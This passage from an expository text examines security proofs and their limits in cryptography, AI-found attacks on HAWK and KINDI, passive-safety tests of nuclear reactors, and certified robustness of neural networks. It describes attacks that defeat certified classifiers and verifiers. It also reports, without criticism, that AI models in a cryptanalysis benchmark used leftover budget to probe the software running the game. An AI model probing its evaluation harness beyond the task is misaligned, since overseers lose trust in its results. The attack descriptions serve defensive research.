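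Cryptographers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, Schneier finds the result exciting as theory but the situations "still highly contrived", and does not expect it to lead to real attacks. Matthew Green is harsher. In *How to prove false statements part 2* (2025), he calls such idealised models bogus and warns that they sometimes create confidence in schemes that are totally insecure. The risk probably depends on who chooses the computation. An attacker has little opportunity when a company proves results about its own fixed program, but if a service accepts programs from strangers, the attacker can submit one for which the attack works. Nobody has turned the idea into an attack on Full Domain Hash.

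### What AI systems broke in 2026

HAWK, another of NIST's nine candidates in May 2026, is a signature scheme based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Leiden University (2026), where two of HAWK's designers had worked or studied, explains that the scheme hides a highly structured lattice by transforming it. An attacker has to recognise that two lattices have the same shape. Saarinen observes that HAWK's proofs became more rigorous over the years while the hard problem they rely on became narrower and less clean, much as SIKE's had been. NIST chose HAWK for its performance and asked for more analysis of that problem.

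On 28 July Anthropic published an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The model discovered a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. The table's figures for the smallest version come from Anthropic, and those for the other two come from *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026).

| Version | Estimated cost of an attack before | Afterwards |
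|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

Anthropic describes the attack as halving the key strength. This slightly overstates the drop, since the exponents in the table fell by between 28% and 41%, and the two larger versions are still far too strong to break in practice. But doubling the keys would have removed most of HAWK's advantage over its rivals, and its designers withdrew it the next day. The attack relied on known mathematics. Daan van Gent, who had worked on an earlier attack, told Leiden University that only one modest step had been missing.

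A claimed attack can also rest on a bad assumption. In June, four other researchers argued that a much faster attack on HAWK would work if four plausible conjectures held. Saarinen implemented it in two days with AI help. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size and in none of 51 at the next size up, and he traced the failures to one of the conjectures.

HAWK's reduction remained valid because the weakness was in the problem it assumed to be hard. Other schemes had faulty proofs. In *CryptanalysisBench*, Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) gave five AI models the source code of 191 schemes and had them play the standard security games. One target was KINDI, a key-agreement scheme from an earlier NIST competition. Schemes like this usually stop attackers from learning secrets through altered ciphertexts by encrypting the decrypted message again and comparing the result with the ciphertext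 received. KINDI's designers left out this check to save time, relying on a lemma that only one ciphertext could produce any given key. The lemma is false, and one of the models, Mythos 5, recovered the secret key by making small changes to a ciphertext.

Of 142 schemes, nearly all without a published practical attack, the models broke 14 at full strength. Only two of the 14, KINDI and the encryption scheme SpoC, had a design flaw. Two more had specifications that left out a necessary requirement, and the other ten had bugs in the reference code. When the models concluded that a full-strength scheme was secure, most used their remaining budget to look for vulnerabilities in the software that ran the game, roughly as a real attacker would.

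Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents search for failures in published constructions and then reviewed the evidence himself. Eight constructions failed at their stated parameters or did not meet their claims, including an electronic voting protocol and a commitment scheme (a digital sealed envelope) that could be opened to show any message. In each case, the underlying problem was still as hard as before, but the construction built on it leaked something the problem was supposed to hide or used random noise with a different distribution from the one in the proof. Olejnik reports that he found a similar failure in a scheme from a peer-reviewed cryptography journal on the day he began to examine it. For a family of permitted noise distributions, the encoding made the noise disappear, so the claimed reduction didn't hold.

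The assumptions behind deployed systems have also come into question. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They have not published the methods, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). If he is right about RSA, the proof for Full Domain Hash is still valid, but its ε is larger than previously supposed.

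The announced weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards for resisting quantum computers. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which libcrux implements, rely on structured lattices. Anthropic has also reported a new quantum attack on such lattices. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of outside cryptographers estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack matters because it scales much better than earlier ones as the lattice's structured components grow, and the group expects the attack to improve. The same batch of results strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

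### The argument over "provable security"

Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes objected to the field's confidence in its proofs. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which circulated from 2004, they argued that the theorem-and-proof style often produced confusing and misleading papers. They disliked using the word "proof" for an argument that only relates one unproved claim to another.

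Koblitz and Menezes found their strongest examples in loose reductions. In a sequel, they put realistic numbers into the published reduction for a well-known random-number generator with a 768-bit modulus. The reduction guaranteed security only against attackers with less than 2⁻²⁶⁴ units of computing time, so it covered no real attacker. They also discussed a variant of Full Domain Hash by Jonathan Katz and Nan Wang, in which the signer adds one bit to each message before hashing it. Solver can then prepare a signature for one value of the bit and place y under the other, so it no longer has to guess among q queries and loses only a factor of about 2. In the numerical example above, the extra bit improves the guarantee from 2⁻⁴⁰ to 2⁻⁷⁹, but Koblitz and Menezes did not believe that it made the scheme any harder to break.

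They also thought that proofs tempted designers to remove safeguards. Hugo Krawczyk's 2005 key-agreement protocol HMQV dropped a check on incoming public keys that its predecessor had used, because the proof seemed to make it unnecessary. Menezes found attacks that the check would have stopped, and a flaw in the proof. KINDI's designers later omitted a safeguard for a similar reason. In 1979, De Millo and colleagues had predicted this effect for verified programs, with much less evidence.

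Oded Goldreich replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006) that misread or mistaken proofs are no argument against rigorous analysis, which gave the field its precise definitions of security. But he thought the random oracle had done more harm than good and that cryptographers should give it up. When Koblitz took the dispute to a general mathematical audience in 2007, Katz wrote to the same journal and called his essay "snobbery at its purest". Katz gave a more useful answer in his textbook with Yehuda Lindell, where they explain that a proof is always relative to a definition and an assumption, so an attacker on a proved scheme has to target one of those. Also in 2007, Ivan Damgård asked both theorists and practitioners to think harder about what a given theorem means in use.

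SIKE, WPA2 and the timing attacks fit Katz and Lindell's description well. OCB2 and KINDI do not, because their proofs were wrong, and OCB2's proof probably discouraged people from looking for flaws for fourteen years. Even so, the remedy for both was more rigour. The designers of TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web pages, invited formal analysis while they were still drafting it. In 2016 Cas Cremers and colleagues found an attack on a proposed feature in time for the designers to change it. For earlier versions of the protocol, most of the proofs came after deployment, as did a long series of attacks.

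### What cryptographers ask for besides a proof

Cryptographic schemes mainly need to be tested by public attack, and the standard cipher AES is trusted on that basis alone, with no reduction to a hard problem. It has survived since 2001, and attacks on weakened versions give some idea of how close attackers have come to breaking the full cipher. A reduction gives no comparable measure. AES with 128-bit keys has ten rounds. In July Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, but the attack still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and, according to Green's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), 2⁸⁹ cipher operations.

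Open competitions organise this work. NIST publishes every candidate, and in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) asked outsiders on NIST's behalf to look for attacks and for errors in the specifications and security proofs. The competitions have a good record of eliminating broken candidates. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 entries from four NIST competitions, nearly all of which lost, and 47 had a known practical attack. All of those except SIKE were eliminated in the first or second round. But surviving for years is evidence of security only if capable people tried to break the scheme, and Green doubts that enough people have ever worked on the hard problems of public-key cryptography, even the older ones like RSA. Failed attacks also count as evidence only if someone publishes them, so CIRG asks AI companies to report which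 systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent on each.

Implementations need their own checks. Saarinen's group uses a slow, readable program to generate test vectors, which are inputs with known correct outputs, and requires the fast version to reproduce them. Test vectors should include forged and malformed inputs that the program must reject, because valid inputs would not have exposed the wrong limit in libcrux's signature check. To test for side-channel leaks, laboratories commonly record a chip's power use many times with one fixed input and many times with random inputs, then compare the two averages at each instant. A t-statistic above 4.5 or below -4.5 counts as a leak. A pass means only that this test found no leak with that number of measurements, so laboratories also try the known attacks.

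Finally, deployments need a plan in case the scheme fails. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and systems that let operators replace a scheme quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, likewise concludes from the December warnings that readiness depends more on the ability to switch schemes than on faith in any one algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their migrations forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Replacing a signature scheme limits the damage from then on. Encrypted messages are harder to protect because an update cannot change copies that somebody else has stored, and the US National Security Agency warns that adversaries are already collecting messages to decrypt later.

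## Inherent safety in reactors and chemical plants, and how it was tested

Physical safety claims are stronger than cryptographic ones in one respect. A cipher can suddenly fail if somebody finds a shortcut for solving the mathematical problem it relies on, but no such discovery would change how heat conducts. Physical claims still depend on the plant being in the state its designers assume, and on which accidents the designers considered. Engineers have tested some of these claims directly by cutting off the cooling of running reactors.

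### Removing a hazard instead of guarding it

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, thought his industry was too quick to accept a hazard and then add alarms, valves and procedures to control it. He wanted designers to ask first whether the plant needed the hazard at all. In 1978 he published an article called "What you don't have, can't leak". A designer can keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it, use it at a lower temperature or pressure, or simplify the plant so there are fewer ways to operate it wrongly.

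The standard example is Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The plant combined phosgene and methylamine to make methyl isocyanate, a very poisonous liquid, and stored it in tanks until the next production step. In December 1984 water got into one tank and set off a reaction. About 40 tonnes of gas escaped and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber and a flare to prevent or limit such a release, but the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service and the scrubber was far too small. Kletz pointed out that methyl isocyanate was neither a raw material nor the product. The company could have made it in small amounts and used it at once, so only a few kilograms could have leaked.

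The Bhopal plant could also have avoided methyl isocyanate entirely by combining the same ingredients in a different order. But that route still uses phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War. Keeping less phosgene in stock may require more deliveries, which moves some of the risk from the plant's neighbours to people along the road. A replacement can also bring an unforeseen hazard. In the 1930s refrigerator makers switched from poisonous gases such as sulphur dioxide to CFCs, which are neither poisonous nor flammable. Decades later, chemists discovered that CFCs destroy the ozone layer. Kletz usually used the term "inherently safer", which allows for such trade-offs.

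### How a reactor can shut down and cool itself

Designers cannot eliminate a nuclear reactor's main hazard, because splitting uranium always produces radioactive fragments, but they can try to remove the need for pumps and emergency power. If such a reactor loses its cooling, it has to stop its own chain reaction and then get rid of the remaining heat.

A chain reaction is steady when the neutrons from each split atom cause, on average, one more atom to split. As the core warms, it expands and more neutrons escape. Hot uranium-238 also absorbs more neutrons without splitting, which physicists call the Doppler effect. Both effects push the average below one, so the power falls. If this feedback is strong enough, the reactor shuts down without a scram, the rapid insertion of neutron-absorbing control rods.

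A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fission fragments go on decaying. By a standard rule of thumb, a reactor that has run for a year at 200 megawatts still produces about 13 megawatts just after shutdown, 2 after an hour and 1 after a day. This decay heat melted three cores at Fukushima in 2011, although the reactors had shut down as intended. A small enough reactor can lose this heat without pumps, by conduction through the core and then by radiation and convection from the vessel wall to cooler surroundings. Size matters because doubling a core's dimensions multiplies its heat by eight but its surface by only four.

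### The EBR-II tests of April 1986

Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II), in Idaho, produced 62.5 megawatts of heat. Its metal fuel and main pumps sat in a large pool of liquid sodium coolant. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes two tests that the staff started at full power on 3 April 1986.

In the first test, the operators cut the power to the main pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. The core heated up for roughly a minute and a half, then the feedback reduced the reactor's power and the temperature dropped. Hot sodium rising through the core kept up some circulation. Temperatures measured near the top of the core agreed well with the prediction.

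In the second test, the staff stopped the separate sodium loop that carries heat from the pool to the steam generators. The pool warmed up, so hotter sodium entered the core and made it expand. A short calculation shows how much warming it took to stop the chain reaction. As the power falls, the fuel cools and its own feedback goes into reverse, which pushes the power back up. The warmer sodium has to cancel that push. In EBR-II the push was 0.30 dollars, the dollar being a unit for how far a chain reaction is from steady, and each extra degree Fahrenheit in the incoming sodium cancelled 0.004 dollars. The chain reaction therefore stopped after the sodium had warmed by

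> 0.30 / 0.004 = 75 °F, or about 42 °C.

The push was small because metal fuel conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium. Most reactors use uranium oxide, which conducts heat poorly and gets much hotter inside. Planchon and colleagues expected an oxide core to do much worse in both accidents.

INL's popular account, *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration*, says that the operators took the shutdown systems out of service, but the technical paper describes a more careful arrangement. For the first test, the staff bypassed the normal loss-of-flow scrams but installed a special one that would act if the core got too hot. Another circuit would have dropped a control rod if the pumps slowed too quickly, and a small auxiliary pump ran on a battery. In the second test, the normal scrams for excess power, low flow and high outlet temperature remained available. The staff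 also switched off the motors that move the control rods, because a rod withdrawn by accident could easily have overpowered the feedback.

The result of the first test also depended on how slowly the pumps stopped. Planchon and colleagues calculated peak temperatures for the fuel's steel cladding, with an allowance for uncertainty. From full power, the peak was 604 °C if the pumps took 600 seconds to stop, 672 °C if they took 300, and 802 °C if they took 95. To get even 95 seconds, the staff had rebuilt the pump controls so that spinning generators kept driving the pumps for a while. They also had to raise the usual limit of 715 °C, after testing fuel in furnaces and running one assembly in the reactor until it failed. If the pumps had stopped much faster at high power, the reactor would have needed a scram. The first test therefore supports a conditional claim:

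> If the pumps take at least 95 seconds to stop and no control rod moves out, EBR-II shuts itself down without damage.

Engineers had objected that nobody could test inherent safety directly without risking the reactor. The EBR-II staff worked up to the final test through 18 other loss-of-flow tests, starting at 17% power, and compared each result with its prediction before running the next.

### Cooling tests in China and Japan

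The HTR-PM, at Shidao Bay in China, has two pebble-bed reactors that each produce up to 250 megawatts of heat. Their fuel is in graphite balls 6 cm across, and helium cools the balls by flowing between them. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, each ball holds about 12,000 grains of uranium oxide in ceramic coatings, which retain radioactive fission products at temperatures up to about 1,620 °C. A cubic metre of the core produces about 3.2 megawatts, roughly a thirtieth as much as in an ordinary pressurised-water reactor.

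Engineers from Tsinghua University tested one reactor on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, dates given in IFLScience's *China has created the first ever meltdown proof nuclear reactor*. With the reactor at 200 megawatts, they switched off the power supply, which stopped the helium blowers and water pumps, and isolated the steam generators. Nuclear Engineering International reports that power and temperature settled in about 35 hours without emergency cooling. Earlier tests of this kind used reactors of no more than 45 megawatts, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test*.

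These tests examined whether decay heat could escape. Unlike the EBR-II tests, they did not show that the reactor could shut itself down, because losing the cooling triggered a scram, which inserted the control rods. *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, by the German reactor-safety organisation GRS, makes this clear and accepts that the tests demonstrated passive cooling on a commercial scale for the first time. Decay heat is roughly proportional to the power before shutdown, so at 250 megawatts there would have been about 25% more decay heat than in the tests.

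A Japanese test covered the missing part on a smaller scale. The HTTR, a 30-megawatt reactor, is also cooled by helium, but its fuel is in fixed graphite blocks. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which operators stopped the core's cooling at full power. They also kept the control rods out, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency. The power fell almost to zero by itself, and the fuel stayed below its limit of 1,600 °C. However, the system that cools the outside of the vessel stayed on. In JAEA's list of tests, operators switched it off only in a 2022 run at 30% power.

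### The AVR and its hidden temperatures

The first pebble-bed reactor, the 46-megawatt AVR, ran at Jülich in Germany from 1967 to 1988. In tests, it shut itself down when operators stopped the cooling without inserting the rods. In a simulated loss of coolant, the highest temperatures measured in the inner core matched the calculations, but the calculations were badly wrong about normal operation.

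The operators could not measure the temperature inside the core directly, because the moving balls destroy ordinary instruments. The helium left at an average of 950 °C, and they relied on a calculation that no fuel ball's surface would exceed 1,070 °C. In September 1986 they began adding 190 graphite balls, each containing 20 wires that melted at different temperatures between 650 and 1,280 °C. Moormann, in *A safety re-evaluation of the AVR pebble bed reactor operation*, gives the results for the 144 balls that had come out by mid-1988.

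| Highest gas temperature around the ball | Balls fed into the inner core | Balls fed into the outer core |
|---|---|---|
| 920 to 1,072 °C | 35% | 0% |
| 1,073 to 1,280 °C | 58% | 69% |
| Above 1,280 °C | 7% | 31% |

The fuel was about 20 °C hotter than the gas. Since every wire in the hottest balls had melted, the true maximum is unknown; Moormann puts it at very roughly 1,400 °C. The authorities withdrew permission to run at 950 °C, and the reactor closed at the end of 1988 before anyone repeated the measurement. As with Ariane's horizontal bias, everyone had relied on a number without checking it under the relevant conditions.

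Moormann, who worked at the Jülich research centre, estimates that several percent of a core's stock of radioactive caesium and strontium had escaped into the cooling circuit, much of it onto graphite dust. He mainly blames the high temperatures. PBMR, a South African company that based its own reactor on the AVR, blamed experimental fuel. In answers printed by Nuclear Engineering International, it added that the high temperatures had not noticeably damaged the fuel. Moormann disputed the fuel explanation, saying that an American reactor had used the same type of fuel without releasing much strontium.

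PBMR attributed the temperatures to some helium bypassing the balls, which left the core with less cooling than planned. In the AVR, the gas also flowed upwards and was hottest at the top, where fresh fuel produced the most power. PBMR's reactor would send the gas downwards. The company's recalculation, *The Re-Evaluation of the AVR Melt-Wire Experiment Using Modern Methods* (2008), identified bypass flow as potentially the largest cause. But its results were preliminary, and it compared them with temperatures measured above the core, not with the melted wires.

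Moormann objected in Nuclear Engineering International that a bypass should have heated the whole core evenly, whereas measurements pointed to hot spots that moved as the balls shifted. He suspected that tightly packed balls had blocked the gas in places. Graphite has about four times as much friction in dry helium as in humid air, and he wrote that every flow experiment outside a reactor had used low-friction conditions. PBMR denied this and cited extensive tests in helium. A note in the files of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) supports neither side. It casts doubt on another common explanation, that graphite projections in the core wall were responsible, and on PBMR's claim that its own fuel would not exceed 1,060 °C.

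After the Fukushima accident, the research centre and the AVR's operating company appointed four outside experts. Küppers, Hahn and colleagues (2014) started from about 200 documents and warned in *Der Versuchsreaktor AVR* that not every question could still be answered from the surviving records. Moormann and Streich (2014) present this report as confirming the main criticisms in *Kugelhaufenreaktoren*, though Moormann was not a neutral reader.

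The cause matters to anyone building another pebble-bed reactor, because a better layout would fix a problem caused by bypass flow, while one caused by the packing of the balls would be inherent in the design. Tsinghua's engineers based their conclusions on the reactor's power and the temperatures of its structures, so their tests cannot rule out hot spots among the balls at full power.

### What US law requires

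The US rule 10 CFR 50.43(e) covers new reactor designs that differ significantly from the water-cooled reactors licensed before 1997, or that rely on "simplified, inherent, passive, or other innovative means" for safety. Applicants must demonstrate each safety feature by analysis, suitable test programmes, experience or a combination of these, and show that the features don't interfere with one another. They also need enough data to assess the computer models used in the safety analysis. The data must cover normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, including with an equilibrium core, the settled mix of fresh and used fuel a reactor reaches after running for some time.

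An applicant can instead test a prototype plant over the same range. US federal regulations (eCFR) define a prototype plant as similar to the standard design in all features and size, though it may have extra safety equipment to protect people during the tests.

Analysis alone may therefore be enough for a particular feature, but only if data support the model behind it. EBR-II's staff checked their model against small disturbances before relying on it for large ones. The data also have to include normal operation, because a model of the AVR checked only against the reactor's loss-of-coolant test would have looked reliable.

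By mid-2026 the code also contained Part 53, a set of licensing rules for any type of reactor, which applicants can choose instead of the older ones. Section 53.440, in a copy published by CustomsMobile, requires "analysis, appropriate test programs, prototype testing, operating experience, or a combination thereof" to show that each design feature meets its criteria. This is almost the same list as before. eCFR's *§ 53.450 Analysis requirements* also requires either a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely various chains of failures are, or another systematic evaluation of risk. Neither set of rules requires a full-scale test of every new design.

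### Could the operators walk away?

Supporters of these reactors often call them "walk-away safe", meaning that the reactor would stay safe even if the staff left. The tests support this claim for a simple loss of cooling. PBMR still planned a cooling system with two backups, but said it was mainly to protect the investment, since an overheated reactor might take a long time to restart.

Critics reply that designers use the claim to justify leaving out other protection. *Experts voice safety concerns about new pebble-bed nuclear reactors* (2018) summarises an article in which Moormann and two scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology object that the HTR-PM has no leak-tight containment building able to withstand high pressure. Moormann thinks the designers left it out to save money, because a large graphite core that can't melt is expensive. PBMR argued that venting the first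 burst of helium through filters is safer than keeping it under pressure in a building that might leak. That makes sense if the helium is fairly clean, but Moormann's case for a sealed building looks stronger if the helium contains dust like the AVR's.

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, reviewed the main alternatives to water-cooled reactors in 2021 and doubted that they would be significantly safer overall. Sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water. In a large sodium-cooled core, boiling can increase the power, because sodium vapour slows and absorbs fewer neutrons than the liquid. This matters much less in a small core like EBR-II's, where many more of the neutrons escape. TerraPower's Natrium, a sodium-cooled design for Wyoming, would produce 840 megawatts of heat, more than 13 times as much as EBR-II. Planchon and colleagues wrote that the helpful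 feedback is typical of metal-fuelled reactors of all sizes. Both positions can be right, since the feedback is supposed to stop the sodium from boiling. Uncertainty about whether it would do so in a much larger core is a good reason to test a prototype, and Lyman wanted regulators to decide whether to require one.

A successful cooling test also does not cover accidents that start in other ways. Moormann warns that quickly withdrawing the control rods of a pebble-bed reactor would destroy fuel before the feedback could stop the reaction. Air can oxidise hot graphite, and water that enters the core can increase the reactor's power. In 1978 about 30 tonnes of water leaked from the AVR's steam generator, which sat above the core. The HTR-PM's steam generator is in a separate, lower vessel. GRS recommends the phrase "a reactor with inherently safe characteristics" and using "inherently safe"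 only for the particular accident that a design excludes.

Sabotage undermines some of the arguments from probability. GRS considers a large early inflow of air relatively unlikely because it would take two leaks at once. That is reasonable for accidental breaks, but a saboteur with explosives could cause both leaks. An attack or an earthquake could also bury the vessel in rubble and trap the decay heat. The older US rules don't require designers to protect a plant against attacks by an enemy of the United States. Part 53 has a section on "attacks and destructive acts", according to Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 53*, and separate security rules cover other saboteurs.

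As a plant ages, the assumptions behind its safety tests can gradually become false. The HTR-PM tests took place about three months before commercial operation began, so the core had probably not yet reached equilibrium and the graphite was almost new. Over time, radiation changes graphite's structure, and dust and contamination build up. Operators would not want to cut a power station's cooling every year to check for these effects, but they could repeat smaller tests throughout its life. At EBR-II, changing the coolant flow by 30% and observing how the power responded gave a highly reliable indication of how the reactor would behave in the full tests. If the response to such a small test changed over the years, the original result might no longer apply.

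## Guarantees for AI systems in use: certified classifiers and confined agents

EBR-II's staff could calculate how much warmer the sodium had to get before the chain reaction stopped. Nobody has such equations for what a trained neural network has learned, but engineers can still give narrow guarantees about AI systems in use today. For a classifier, they can show that small changes to an input do not change the label it receives. For an agent, a language model with tools such as email or a bank account, they can limit what hostile text in its data can make it do.

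### How randomised smoothing works

An attacker can often change the label a neural network gives an image by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. They have trained many networks to resist such changes, but stronger attacks later broke many of these defences. A certified classifier comes with a guarantee for each image that every other image within a stated distance of it gets the same label.

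Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a guarantee of this kind that works with any base classifier, however large. The method has four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every pixel value. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the base classifier on each copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.
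4. From the counts, work out a lower bound p_A on the probability of that label and an upper bound p_B on the probability of any other, then calculate a radius R:

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The theorem is that no change smaller than R alters the most likely label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1.

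With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, an attacker limited to this radius could change 100 pixel values by about 30 steps each. An attacker who changed all 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image equally could change each by less than one step.

Cohen and colleagues prove the guarantee by finding the worst base classifier that fits the probabilities. That classifier separates the labels with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Before the change, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud of noisy copies, and 99% of them are on the original side. A change of 0.5 moves the cloud by one standard deviation and leaves 91% there. A change of 1.16 moves the centre of the cloud onto the boundary, and the share falls to half. Any other base classifier with the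 same probabilities keeps at least as many copies on the original side, so a smaller change can't alter its label. They also proved that the probabilities alone can't justify a larger radius.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the certificate also depends on a statistical test. If 1,000 noisy copies of an image all get the same label, p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. The same result with 100,000 copies raises the radius to 1.91, but requires running the network 100,000 times for one image.

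Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In 2019 no other certified defence worked on it.

| Radius | Correct label, with a certificate for this radius | Correct label with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Noisier copies allow a larger radius, but the base classifier then finds the images harder to recognise.

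### Wrong labels with valid certificates

The researchers could count correct labels because ImageNet includes the right label for each image. Images classified in use have no such reference label, and a certificate doesn't show whether the classifier's label is correct. If the classifier gives the same wrong label to an image and everything near it, the image gets a certificate as easily as a correctly labelled one.

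The radius also excludes changes that people would hardly notice. Brightening the whole 224 × 224 image by 10 steps out of 255 moves it a distance of about 15, or 13 times the radius in the example.

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited both gaps. They changed images smoothly and by much more than the certified radius, searching for versions that received both a wrong label and a strong certificate. One altered picture of a black swan was certified as a hook. The less restricted form of their attack succeeded on every test image for which the smoothed classifier returned a label. The table compares the average radii, including those for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

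| Images | σ | Radius for natural images | Radius for wrongly labelled attack images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

These certificates are all consistent with the theorem. But on CIFAR-10, a system that treated a large radius as a sign of a genuine image would have ranked the fake images above the real ones. The attack was less successful on ImageNet at the two higher noise levels, though Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels there to save computing time.

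Certificates can help an attacker, because they mark out a region that the attacker doesn't need to search. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses this information and finds the smallest successful change 74% more often than comparable attacks. A service that shows its certificates to anonymous users therefore gives any attackers among them useful information.

### Proofs about the network itself

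Smoothing needs only the base classifier's answers, while other verifiers analyse the network's own arithmetic. Most start from a range of inputs and calculate bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer. If a pixel value is between 0.4 and 0.6, a neuron that doubles it outputs a value between 0.8 and 1.2. Such bounds quickly become loose. If two neurons double the same pixel, the difference between their outputs is always 0, but simple bounds allow anything from −0.4 to 0.4. When the bounds are too loose for a proof, the verifier splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a certain neuron is active. If this is undecided for k neurons, there may be 2^k cases, so some proofs take days.

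Many verifiers also treat computer arithmetic as exact, although computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216, so the order of additions can affect the result. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can use these rounding errors. They darkened images until a verifier called MIPVerify could only just prove the labels robust, then found images inside the supposedly safe range that the network labelled differently when run. Rounding varies between processors, and between methods on one processor, so they had to search separately for each implementation.

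Jia and Rinard also considered an attacker who supplies the network as well as the images. Such an attacker can fool a verifier more easily, which matters to a company that accepts outside models because they passed verification. They propose either accounting for rounding in the proof or using networks that avoid floating-point numbers.

The field measures its progress in an annual competition. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 sets (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, about 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the rest.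 The runner-up, which its developers had built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, settled 3,108.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG16, has 138 million parameters. The vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, have only about 70,000. GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. Parameter count is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because a large network is easier to verify when few of its inputs vary. One set of problems includes networks with 67 million parameters but two inputs.

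Even small image classifiers are still hard to certify. One problem set comes from six networks that researchers had trained specifically to be easy to certify. Before the competition, they gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions, and it ran out of time on 2,994. On CIFAR-10, the standard network labelled 83.5% of images correctly, and the verifier certified 66.0% when every pixel value could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained for changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. A wider network for the 2-step range labelled 85.4% correctly, but the verifier certified only 60.3%. The verifier timed out on another 14.3%, so the wider network may still be more robust than the standard one.

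In the competition's text problems, the proofs cover only two small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proofs leave out the separate language model that first turns each sentence into numbers. They apply only to the smallest box of numbers that contains a set of known rewordings, so a new rewording may fall outside it. Proposals for guaranteed safe AI seek much broader proofs about how a system's actions affect the world.

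Verifiers also have bugs. In their competition, a wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers. A claimed proof earns the points unless a rival tool produces a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unnoticed. The 2026 results list 955 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for one tool, 94 for another and one for the winner. The largest count is partly due to a late bug in how that tool wrote out its counterexamples, so these figures don't give the number of false proofs. One problem set has known answers and is there to catch wrong ones.

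Rounding also remains a problem. The 2026 rules check each counterexample in one fixed version of the software that runs the networks. Ladner and colleagues accept that cases very close to the boundary can come out differently elsewhere. In the longer term, they want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Lean does.

### Testing a certified classifier

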